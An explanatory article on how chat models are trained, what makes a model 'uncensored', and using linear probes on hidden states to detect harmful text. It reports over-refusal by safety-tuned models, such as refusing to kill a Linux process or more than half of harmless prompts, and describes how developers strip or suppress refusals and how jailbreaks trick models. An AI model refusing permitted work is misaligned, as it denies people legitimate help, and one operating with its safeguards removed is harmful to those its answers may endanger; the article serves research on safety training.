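# Uncensored chat models and their use as probes for harmful content

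## How chat models are trained and what their hidden states are

An uncensored chat model is a language model that follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, as most chat models have. Some people want one because it answers requests that other models refuse. Some safety researchers instead give it text, ignore any reply it would make, and examine the numbers it computes while processing the text, on the theory that harmful and harmless text produce different numbers. Whether this works depends on what a model learns at each stage of its training and on what those numbers are.

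### Pretraining

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the program and, after each prediction, adjust the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. In the sentence "The kettle boiled and she made the tea", for example, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so at the end it is given everything up to "the" and the correct answer is "tea". Over trillions of such predictions, the parameters come to encode grammar, facts and a good deal about how people write on every subject, including crime and cruelty.

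Pretraining produces a base model and uses most of the computing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage in training a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory. The team trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then for a shorter run on long documents. For the version with 32 billion parameters, these steps took about 47 days and everything after them took about nine.

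A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", as in a list of quiz questions. The book also compares real outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

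### Instruction tuning and preference training

Instruction tuning turns a base model into a chat model. Developers continue training the model on requests paired with good answers. For example, the request might be "Suggest a use for stale bread" and the answer "Tear it up, toss it in oil and bake it for ten minutes to make croutons." The training still uses next-token prediction, but developers normally count only the errors in the answer, so the model is trained to produce replies rather than requests. From many such pairs, it learns that a request calls for a reply, roughly what a reply looks like, and where to end it.

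The set of instruction examples can be small compared with the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused Olmo 3's recipe, reports that it included 2.1 million instruction examples. Lambert estimates that an excellent result takes around a million, and academic experiments often use only a couple of thousand. This has encouraged the view that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that the later stages only teach it a manner of speaking. Lambert agrees that a few examples can shift a model's behaviour substantially, but he thinks the view is wrong in general, because further training on mathematics problems raises scores across a range of reasoning tests. The dispute matters here because the case for using an uncensored model to detect harmful content depends on the model having already learned the relevant distinctions in pretraining.

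Preference training usually follows instruction tuning. Each example is a request with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. For the request "Explain to my eight-year-old why the sky is blue", the preferred answer might be two plain sentences about sunlight bouncing off the air, and the rejected one a paragraph on wavelengths with an equation in it. Both are correct. An instruction pair gives the model only an acceptable reply, while a preference pair also gives it one to move away from. This suits qualities like tone and tact that are hard to write down as rules.

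In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is then sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turning 0 into 0.5, 3 into about 0.95 and −3 into about 0.05. The chat model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chat model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the pairs themselves. Many recent training recipes, including Olmo 3's, finish with another round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

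### Safety data and refusals

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. The training described so far does not specifically teach models to refuse harmful requests. Developers add this behaviour through safety data, which also consists of instruction pairs and preference pairs. For example, an instruction pair could match the request "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" with the answer "I can't help you get into someone else's account. If you are worried about something specific, tell me what has happened." A preference pair could use the same request, with that answer marked as better and a set of working instructions marked as worse. *TuCo* (2025) reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma had safety data in their training, whereas Mistral and Vicuna were trained only to follow instructions.

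Refusing a request for safety differs from declining because the model lacks the answer. Developers train these behaviors with different data, and the two kinds of training can interfere. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the order of training and found that a model lost much of its general ability when safety training came first, but kept it when safety training came second. Below, "refusal" means refusing for safety.

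The model contains no list of forbidden subjects, though many chat products add separate filters that check messages before and after the model handles them. The model learns from examples and generalises from whatever the refused requests have in common, which is sometimes the wrong thing. Lambert reproduces a reply from the early days of chat models to a user who wanted to kill a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program. The model declined to advise on harming "Linux processes or any other living being". In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers tuned three small models on harmful prompts with safe refusals. Two of the models then withstood more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest 75%, but they also rejected over 20% of prompts that only looked harmful. Early in training, the smallest model refused ordinary prompts with a probability of about 10%.

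The wording of the answers in safety examples matters as well as the choice of requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tuned four base models on 1,024 general instruction pairs and 256 safety pairs each. A typical safety answer has a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by a reason. Keeping the requests fixed, they trained some copies on both parts, some on the statement alone and some on the reason alone. Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts answered only 39% and 41% of the harmless questions that resembled harmful ones in two test sets. Trained on the reason alone, it answered 71% and 60%, while its rate of compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Their explanation is that a stock phrase repeated over hundreds of examples becomes attached to surface features such as the verb "blow up", while a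 reason has to refer to what the person is asking. The models were small and another language model judged the answers, though human checks agreed with it well. The results are still good evidence that a model learns from its examples both when to refuse and how to phrase the refusal.

Developers who want a balance between refusing and answering therefore include examples of both in the training data. *Command A* (2025), a paper on a business-oriented chat model, split the safety data into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. It found that instruction tuning was more efficient at making the model safe, and that preference training was crucial for stopping it from refusing too much.

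*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the instruction-tuned version 3.0%, and the final chat version 3.9%. Safety data made up a small part of the training between the base and final versions. One safety set, CoCoNot, accounts for 10,957 of the 2.1 million instruction examples. But the stages differ in all their data, so these figures don't show how much of the drop the safety examples caused.

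### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The software first splits a message into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a lookup table, the embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the top layer, a final calculation converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the first token of the reply.

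Models with about 7 billion parameters commonly have 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter models that Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* have 80. In Llama 2 7B, each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. A twenty-token message produces 640 hidden states in a 32-layer model, 20 at each layer. Zhou and colleagues, like many others, kept only the last token's state at each layer. The model uses that state to predict its reply, and the state can draw on every token before it and has the same length however long the message is. They also tried the last token's embedding, before the first layer. Simple classifiers using that embedding did little better than guessing whether the message was malicious, as one would expect, because the embedding depends only on the last token.

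The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything a person could name. Together, they are the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so each message has a position there. The question is then whether harmful messages occupy a different region from harmless ones.

A company that offers its model only through a website returns text but not hidden states. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and change, so outsiders can record its hidden states at any layer and train it further. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight models from fully open ones such as Olmo, whose makers also publish the training data and intermediate versions. Alibaba, by contrast, released the parameters of its Qwen 3 32B chat model but no base version, so nobody outside the company can compare the chat model with its version from before instruction tuning.

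### Linear probes and principal component analysis

A linear probe is about the simplest instrument for reading a hidden state. It computes

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, say of a message's last token at layer 15. The symbol w stands for a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h means that one multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. The single number b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid, the same function as in the reward model, turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the message is harmful.

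To fit a probe, researchers collect messages labelled "harmful" or "harmless", run them through the model and save the hidden states. They then search for the w and b that push the scores of harmful messages towards 1 and those of harmless messages towards 0. The standard penalty is −log(score) for a harmful message and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one. The model's own parameters do not change, and the probe for Llama 2 7B has only 4,097 numbers to fit. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses this formula on hidden states from before the model generates any tokens, so the probe's score cannot depend on the reply. However, its probe has a slightly different target, which is whether the input will draw a harmful response.

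Linear probes are deliberately simple, because a large and flexible classifier may succeed by working out the distinction for itself from the hidden states. If a weighted sum succeeds, the hidden states already contained the distinction in an easily readable form. Papers use the word "probe" loosely. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) calls its classifiers lightweight probes, and they are tiny beside the model they read, but with 12.6 million parameters they are not linear probes in the sense above. Even a weighted sum may fit chance patterns in the sample when it has thousands of weights and only a few hundred messages to learn from, so researchers test probes on messages they left out of the fitting. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), for instance, divides its 400 or 600 social-media posts into five parts, fits a probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and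 rotates until each part has been used for testing. It repeats this separately for every layer.

Researchers use principal component analysis to plot 4,096-dimensional hidden states on a two-dimensional chart. The method subtracts the average hidden state from each one, finds the direction along which the points vary most, and then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. Each message's positions along those two directions become its horizontal and vertical coordinates on the chart. The calculation uses no labels, but researchers usually colour the points afterwards to see whether harmful and harmless messages separate.

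A probe, by contrast, uses the labels from the start and searches for the direction that best separates them. If the messages differ most in language or length, those differences will dominate the chart and the colours may overlap, even though a probe could separate them along a direction with less variation. When the colours do separate, harmfulness (or something that goes with it in that collection of messages, such as topic) is among the largest differences in the cloud, and the chart shows it without using the labels to choose its directions.

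### Measuring a detector

To use a probe as a detector, someone has to choose a threshold score above which it flags a message. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the detector flags 80 of the harmful messages and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the detector classifies correctly, here 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 64%, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the detector flags, here 80%. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.71. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

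Accuracy overstates how well a detector works when harm is rare. In this test, a detector that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. F1 depends on which class is being detected. For a harm detector that class is harmful text, but Kim and Kim, who study false refusals, count the harmless questions a model answers. Scores also vary widely between test sets. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* reach an F1 of 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others.

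AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing layers and models, but it tends to overstate how well a detector will work in use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on base models and found that their AUC held up on later models built from those base models, including chat models. However, a threshold that suited one dataset did not suit another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

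## What makes a chat model uncensored

Leaving out safety data may not be enough to produce a chat model that answers everything. In early 2023 several open chat models refused requests, although their makers had mainly set out to teach them to follow instructions. *Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, a developer who trains open-weight models, explains why they refused and describes how he made versions that complied. He released these versions under the name "uncensored".

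### Refusals inherited from ChatGPT

Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, three early open chat models, were each made by tuning a base model such as Meta's LLaMA. Tuning required thousands of requests paired with good answers, and the cheap way to get the answers was to ask one of OpenAI's models, usually ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, so some of its answers were refusals, and these went into the training sets as good answers. According to Hartford, a model tuned on such a set learns when and how to refuse.

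In one example he gives from WizardLM's data, the request asks the model to imagine being a spy and to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of a list of quotations about success. The answer is a refusal on the grounds that espionage is illegal or unethical. The request is a word puzzle, and the refusal seems to be triggered by the word "spy" and the talk of avoiding detection. Kim and Kim found that stock refusals become tied to surface features, which suggests that a new model trained on many examples like this one would learn to refuse based on such features.

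Inheritance also explains why people classify the same model differently. *TuCo* lists Vicuna among the models trained only to follow instructions, while Hartford lists it among the aligned ones. Both can be right, because training data taken from ChatGPT's answers can include safety examples that no one chose to add. The content of the examples is what matters, and the developer's intentions are a poor guide to it.

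Hartford removed as many refusals and "biased answers" as he could find from WizardLM's data, a set of about 70,000 examples, and trained the original LLaMA base model on the rest exactly as WizardLM's developers had. Since the base model and the training recipe stayed the same, any large difference between WizardLM and WizardLM-Uncensored should come from the missing examples.

That is close to a controlled experiment, but Hartford did not report it as one. In his essay, he tests the new model on a single request, for crude insults, and prints ChatGPT's refusal of the same request. He calls his model "much more compliant" but does not compare it with the original WizardLM or report refusal rates. Kim and Kim's experiments provide better evidence that models learn to refuse from examples.

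Hartford's next family of models, Dolphin, applied the same idea to far more data. In his announcement of the dataset, Hartford describes about 1 million tasks with answers from GPT-4 and about 3.5 million with answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The tasks came from FLANv2, a public collection of language exercises, and the mixture followed Microsoft's published recipe for its Orca model. He then filtered out "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias". Avoidance presumably means replies that sidestep a question without refusing to answer.

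On the card for the first Dolphin model (the description page released with it), Hartford warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests and advises people to add their own "alignment layer" before offering it to the public. According to its card, Quixi AI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* was likewise meant to have no built-in alignment, so that people could add alignment "of any sort" separately. Letting people add their own alignment is one of four arguments Hartford makes for releasing such models. The others are cultural choice, legitimate uses that aligned models refuse, and the owner's right to control software on their own computer.

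### A definition by training history

An uncensored model is a chat model that its makers instruction-tuned without safety data, or on data with the refusals removed. The definition is based on how the model was trained, not on how often it refuses, so two models that answer the same requests can be classified differently.

This section classifies uncensored models by their training history because that history affects what a probe can show about harm recognition. Suppose a model never refuses, but a linear probe can still separate harmful from harmless messages in its hidden states. If the model never had safety data, the difference must come from pretraining or ordinary instruction examples. If somebody trained the model to refuse and then suppressed the refusals, the difference may be left over from the safety training. Testing whether models recognise harm without safety training therefore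 requires a model that never had safety data.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of how criminals use uncensored models. They count any model that can produce harmful text because it lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards. Five of the ten most downloaded models in their ranking are base models, including the first, Mistral 7B, with about 20 million downloads. No WizardLM-Uncensored or Dolphin model appears in that top ten, though one of each is among the ten with the most "likes". The broad definition suits their subject, since criminals have no reason to care how a model came to answer harmful requests.

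*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by 10a Labs of who produces and distributes such models, defines "uncensoring" as intentionally stripping the safety guardrails from an open-weight model, and lists training on refusal-filtered data as one technique. But Hartford applied it to LLaMA's base version, which Meta had not tuned to refuse, so its parameters had no guardrails to strip. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) sorts models into base models, instruction-tuned models, and instruction-tuned models whose safety components somebody has removed or disabled. It treats safety as part of instruction tuning, so it has no category for a chat model that never had safety components.

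The table sets uncensored models beside the six kinds that people most often confuse with them.

| Kind of model | Follows instructions? | Safety data in training | Why it may answer harmful requests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored model | Yes | None, or refusals taken out | Its examples show requests followed by answers, with few or no refusals | WizardLM-13B-Uncensored |
| Base model | Not reliably | None added | It continues any text | Mistral 7B |
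| Chat model with little safety data | Yes | Unknown, probably small | Its makers did not concentrate on refusals | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
| Safety-removed model | Yes | Yes | Somebody suppressed its refusals afterwards | Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | None, by design | Raters rewarded helpfulness alone | Anthropic's 2022 research models |
| Model trained on toxic text | Usually | Varies | Its examples include harmful text | HitlerGPT |
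| Aligned model tricked by a prompt | Yes | Yes | The wording gets around its refusals | Any aligned chat model |

### Near neighbours

A base model is the easiest to tell apart from an uncensored chat model, because it has had no instruction tuning and may continue the text of a harmful request instead of answering it.

Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 is harder to classify. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) say they tuned it on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data, but they do not name the datasets. They offered the model as a "simple and preliminary demonstration" that people could easily adapt their base model. Public instruction data of that period often contained ChatGPT's answers, so the datasets may have included some refusals. Kim and Kim found that a later version, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, complied with about 70% of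 the harmful requests in a benchmark, but they could not trace the cause because Mistral has not disclosed its alignment data. Mistral's models may behave much like uncensored ones, but nobody outside the company can confirm that they meet the definition.

Developers make a safety-removed model by suppressing an aligned model's refusals, either by retraining it or by altering its parameters directly. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* predicts that such models will behave more like base models but keep subtle differences caused by their earlier tuning. Those differences make them doubtful evidence of what a model learns without safety data.

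The boundary between uncensored and safety-removed models is easy to cross without noticing. *AISA* (2026) uses uncensored variants of Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, made by tuning on helpfulness data, such as the Dolphin set, with no safety data. It describes the Mistral variant as "minimal alignment rather than active safety removal", but names Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as "the base instruct-tuned model" from which the Llama 3.1 variant was obtained. That variant is safety-removed if it was tuned from the Instruct model, which Meta had already trained to refuse, and uncensored if it was tuned from Meta's pretrained version. The paper's wording allows both readings, and a study of harm recognition would have to establish which is right.

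Helpful-only models come from inside companies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early published case at Anthropic, which later released the Claude models. The researchers collected two separate sets of preferences from crowdworkers, who mostly chatted with 52-billion-parameter models. For the helpfulness set, workers asked for help with any text task and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the one to avoid. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

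Bai and colleagues kept the helpfulness and harmlessness data separate, so they could train some models on both and others, called helpful-only models, on helpfulness data alone. They report that people could draw harmful replies from the helpful-only models far more easily than from the models trained on both. They note that OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT was also trained on human preferences without harmlessness data, and their contribution was to train both versions and compare them.

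A helpful-only model also learns to comply differently from Hartford's. He deletes each refusal along with the request that prompted it, so his model has no example of that situation to learn from. A reward model, by contrast, scores every reply. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful of two replies. This means they usually scored the more harmful reply higher, presumably because a reply that assists with a bad request looks more helpful than one that declines. Reinforcement learning against such a reward model could therefore push a chat model towards compliance with harmful requests.

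In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers started with "purely helpful" assistants and then trained them to be harmless as well. Five months later, Hartford proposed the same order for open models, except that the model's owner would choose the second stage.

Models trained on toxic text are often labelled "uncensored" too. Lin and colleagues distinguish between "de-aligned" datasets, which have had refusals and other ethical content removed, and toxic datasets, which contain harmful text. They found 454 models built on toxic data and 183 built on de-aligned data, so most of the "uncensored" models that they could trace to either kind of dataset do not fit Hartford's description. One model built on toxic data is HitlerGPT, a small model tuned on Hitler's speeches, books and letters.

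The researchers also took 500 answers from each of several datasets and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was toxic. The two toxic sets averaged 376 toxic answers, seven ordinary sets made with safety moderation averaged 15, and the single de-aligned set had 2. One set cannot represent all de-aligned data, but the result is consistent with the idea that filtering out refusals need not add anything harmful. Unlike a model trained on toxic data, which has seen examples of harmful answers, an uncensored model has mostly seen ordinary requests with ordinary answers, and it carries the habit of answering over to harmful requests.

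A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks an aligned model into answering a harmful request, for example by putting the request in a story or hiding it in other text. It affects only one conversation. The model's parameters stay the same, so the next user who asks plainly will get a refusal.

### Hard cases

Cognitive Computations, the group Hartford founded and later renamed Quixi AI, writes on the card for its *WizardLM-1.0-Uncensored-Llama2-13b* that no model is "truly uncensored" because LLaMA "has inherent ethical beliefs". The group claims only that this model is more compliant than the original. It repeats the statement on the card for *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored*.

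Base models sometimes refuse requests. *MLLMEraser* (2025) reports that the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that handles both text and images, refused when asked to review a product it had not used and to include false information, although it had received no specialised alignment. The paper argues that safety training strengthens a tendency that is already present. This is one case study, chosen to illustrate the point, so it cannot show how common such refusals are.

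A base model could have picked up the tendency in at least two ways. Pretraining text is full of people objecting to things and turning each other down, and more recent text also includes chatbot replies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out training on other models' output for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral, so it uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean comparison. Chatbot replies are a less likely explanation for the LLaMA models that Hartford's group worked on, since most of their pretraining text predates ChatGPT.

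Neither explanation changes the definition, which concerns the training added after pretraining. But "uncensored" cannot mean "never refuses", because a base model can refuse some requests without safety data. Such a model must distinguish those requests from others in some way, though it might rely only on a few alarming words.

Filtering refusals out of the training data can leave some behind. Hartford wrote that he removed "as many" as possible, and his group's later cards describe the data only as "intended to reduce" them. If missed refusals made up 1% of a 70,000-example set, there would be 700 of them, more than the 256 safety pairs Kim and Kim used, though heavily diluted among other examples. Nobody has published a number below which leftover refusals stop mattering.

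Lin and colleagues tried to measure how many refusals remained. They searched the same samples of 500 answers for 227 stock refusal phrases and found none in the de-aligned set, against an average of 58 in the ordinary sets. However, they had collected the phrases from scripts that dataset makers use to remove refusals, so their check would probably miss the same refusals the scripts miss. The toxic sets averaged 96.5 matches, more than the ordinary ones. Some of those matches may come from preference data, in which the refusal is the answer a model is trained to avoid, and a phrase search does not separate these from ordinary refusals. "Refusals taken out" is best understood to mean that somebody made a serious attempt to remove them and said so, but that some remain.

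Whether a chat model is uncensored depends largely on what one counts as harm. Most users would call a model censored if it were trained to refuse questions about a ruling party but never requests for malware. Such a model would have no safety data, meaning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so for studying harm recognition it belongs with the uncensored models, with a note about its political refusals. Perplexity's r1-1776 is roughly the reverse. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Lin and colleagues list r1-1776 as uncensored, and it has the second-most likes on their list, but Perplexity was trying to remove its political refusals.

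The two categories also overlap. Lin and colleagues tested models on harmful prompts in eleven categories, including political campaigning and tailored financial advice as well as malware and child abuse. These categories follow the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Meta. A request for a campaign leaflet is "harmful" there because a company has decided not to offer that service, so a model that writes one is not failing to recognise a danger.

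Developers can also make an uncensored model refuse without retraining it. They can use a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's messages that instructs the model how to behave. On the card for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Cognitive Computations tells owners to use the system prompt to set the "tone and alignment" of the replies, and says that the owner decides the guidelines. Jiang and colleagues similarly gave Mistral 7B Instruct a short system prompt asking for care, respect and truth and for no harmful or unethical content. With it, they report, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in their test. It still explained how to kill a Linux process, which Llama 2 13B Chat refused to do under its own system prompt. The quality of Mistral's general answers dropped slightly, from 6.84 to 6.58 out of ten on the MT-Bench test.

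That was the developer's own test on 175 prompts, and the paper reports no attempt to get around the instruction. The prompt does not change the model's parameters, so an uncensored model with a safety prompt is still uncensored, just as an aligned model is still aligned during a jailbreak. A website that uses the prompt may give safe responses, but anyone who downloads the model can leave the prompt out. The prompt also changes the hidden states of the message that follows, so a probe fitted without the prompt may give different scores with it.

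The Dolphin name covers several of these cases. The first Dolphin was an uncensored model made by filtering data. Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano is a safety-removed version of a model by another company, Arcee AI. Dolphin's developers write that it "directly decensors" that model, using reinforcement learning designed to remove alignment. Venice.ai commissioned a third version, for which it reports a refusal rate of 2.2%. According to 10a Labs, that version's maker combined tuning with a technique for altering the parameters. If a study says only that it used "a Dolphin model", readers cannot tell whether the model ever had safety training.

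### The word "uncensored" and the problem of bias

The word "uncensored" suggests that a full set of answers existed and that somebody suppressed part of it. This fits a safety-removed model fairly well, since the aligned version often could have produced the answer but had learned not to. It fits WizardLM-Uncensored less well, because nobody had trained its base model to refuse. The word also covers both instructions for a crime and unpopular opinions. People who sell models use it as a matter of degree. The developers of Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* describe their goal as the "most uncensored version" of a Mistral model. "Aligned" is ambiguous too. Hartford uses it for refusals and political slant, while many researchers use it for anything that makes a model do what people want, including following instructions. An uncensored model is partly aligned in that wider sense,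 so "minimal alignment" in *AISA* is not a contradiction.

Hartford's filter removed answers it treated as biased, as well as refusals. A reader commenting under his essay objected to this, writing that refusals are fairly easy to spot but asking how anyone would identify a biased answer, and whether removing such answers would just give the model Hartford's own bias.

The objection is valid but limited. Suppose a training set has 100 answers about gun control, of which 60 favour stricter laws and 40 oppose them. If someone deletes 30 of the 60 as biased, the remaining answers lean the other way, 40 to 30. Whether this corrects a slant or creates one depends on what a balanced set would have looked like, which filtering cannot show. Hartford also gives little evidence that the original answers were slanted. He says one can observe that ChatGPT has a "liberal and progressive political bias",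 but offers no test.

Removing only the refusals would be easier to defend, but it would not produce neutral data either. If ChatGPT had written jokes about one group and refused to write them about another, deleting the refusals would leave only the jokes about the first group and hide the fact that ChatGPT had refused to write the others.

Hartford's essay contains an unintended partial reply. He argues that no single correct alignment exists and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, built on an unaligned one. On that view, the starting model need not be neutral, because its owner will adjust it. But people who use it unchanged will get the judgement of whoever filtered the training data instead of OpenAI's. They will find that judgement harder to notice, because removing an answer from the training data leaves no refusal to reveal the removal.

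## How a chat model behaves without safety data

Researchers can measure the effect of safety data by training the same base model several times and changing only the safety data. In these experiments, models trained without it answer many more harmful requests and do about as well at everything else. How cautious they remain varies a lot between experiments.

### Adding safety data in steps

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They added between 0 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset, then tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures. The safety examples started as questions that hired workers had used to provoke an Anthropic model. The researchers reworded these as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write the answers, most of which were refusals. They saw much the same pattern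 in all three tuned models.

With no added safety data, the LLaMA 7B model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores, which a separate model assigned on a scale from 0 to 4, fell once the training mixture included 100 safety examples, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. Other abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.16 without safety data and 77.09 with all 2,000 examples. Alpaca's answers may include a few inherited refusals, so the model trained without added safety data may still have seen some, but any refusals it had seen did little to restrain it.

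Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions obeyed malicious commands more often than models trained on the same examples phrased as commands.

### Taking refusals out

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports the kind of comparison that Hartford did not make, using another dataset. The researchers started with Tulu2Mix, a general mixture of about 300,000 instruction examples that included some refusals. Some of these examples refused at first and then complied, so the researchers used keywords to find and delete examples with refusals. They tuned the Llama 2 7B base model separately on the original mixture, the filtered mixture, and the filtered mixture plus 200,000 purpose-made safety examples. The second model is uncensored by the definition used here.

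| Training data | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Toxic text about groups (ToxiGen) | Refusals of harmful requests (XSTest) | Refusals of harmless requests (XSTest) | General chat, out of 10 (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 20.8% | 3.3% | 83.0% | 9.6% | 5.87 |
| Refusals filtered out | 59.1% | 65.9% | 79.5% | 8.4% | 5.84 |
| Filtered, plus safety examples | 3.1% | 0.2% | 86.5% | 8.8% | 6.29 |

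Filtering nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, without changing the general chat score. It barely changed refusals on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar. The filtered model still refused about four in five of XSTest's harmful requests. These requests are short and blunt, which may make them easier to refuse, and the two tests also use different judges. Testing the model only on XSTest would have missed the increase in harmful answers found on HarmBench.

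The researchers also tried adding existing public safety datasets to the filtered mixture. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of HarmBench requests, slightly more than the model trained without safety data. Most of the public data consisted of preference pairs, and the researchers suspect that the preferred answer was often merely the better of two poor ones.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one tuned on the full training mixture and the other on the same mixture without its safety datasets. Removing the safety data lowered the average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7. None of the eleven other scores, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, changed by more than 1.9 points. The paper calls safety data "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that adding or removing it has little effect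 on other skills.

A score of 74.7 is high for a model trained without safety datasets, but the team did not search the remaining data for refusals. GPT-4o wrote many of those answers, so the model may have learned refusals from them, as the early open models did. A model trained with all refusals filtered out would probably comply more.

Ettinger and colleagues trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on an instruction set of 2.25 million examples, of which about 86,000, just under 4%, were safety examples. They tested the effect of safety data by adding it to a small mixture of 100,000 reasoning examples. The average over nine general tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9, mostly because open-ended chat improved, which ordinary conversation data might also have achieved. They report no safety score for these runs, so the test shows that safety data did little harm to general ability but not how much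 safety it added.

Experiments have given different results for how much safety data a model needs. Bianchi and colleagues got a large effect from 500 safety examples among 20,000. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, 2,000 among 150,000 already made a clear difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to handle more than 95% of prompts correctly. Much of the gap probably comes from the tests. Bianchi and colleagues asked for harmful things directly, while the later team also tested requests disguised with jailbreaks and counted wrongly refused harmless prompts as failures.

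### False refusals and a harmless question

Safety data can also make a model refuse too much. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of them.

The balance of harmful and harmless requests in the safety data matters as much as the number of examples. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model whose safety data contained only harmful requests refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. With harmless look-alikes in the mixture, it refused 1.6%. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Without harmless examples, models gave harmful answers to only 1.3% to 2.0% of harmful requests but refused up to 54.7% of harmless ones. Adding harmless examples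 greatly reduced the false refusals but raised harmful answers to between 4.0% and 7.3%. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) describes the extreme case of training five models on refusals alone. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps.

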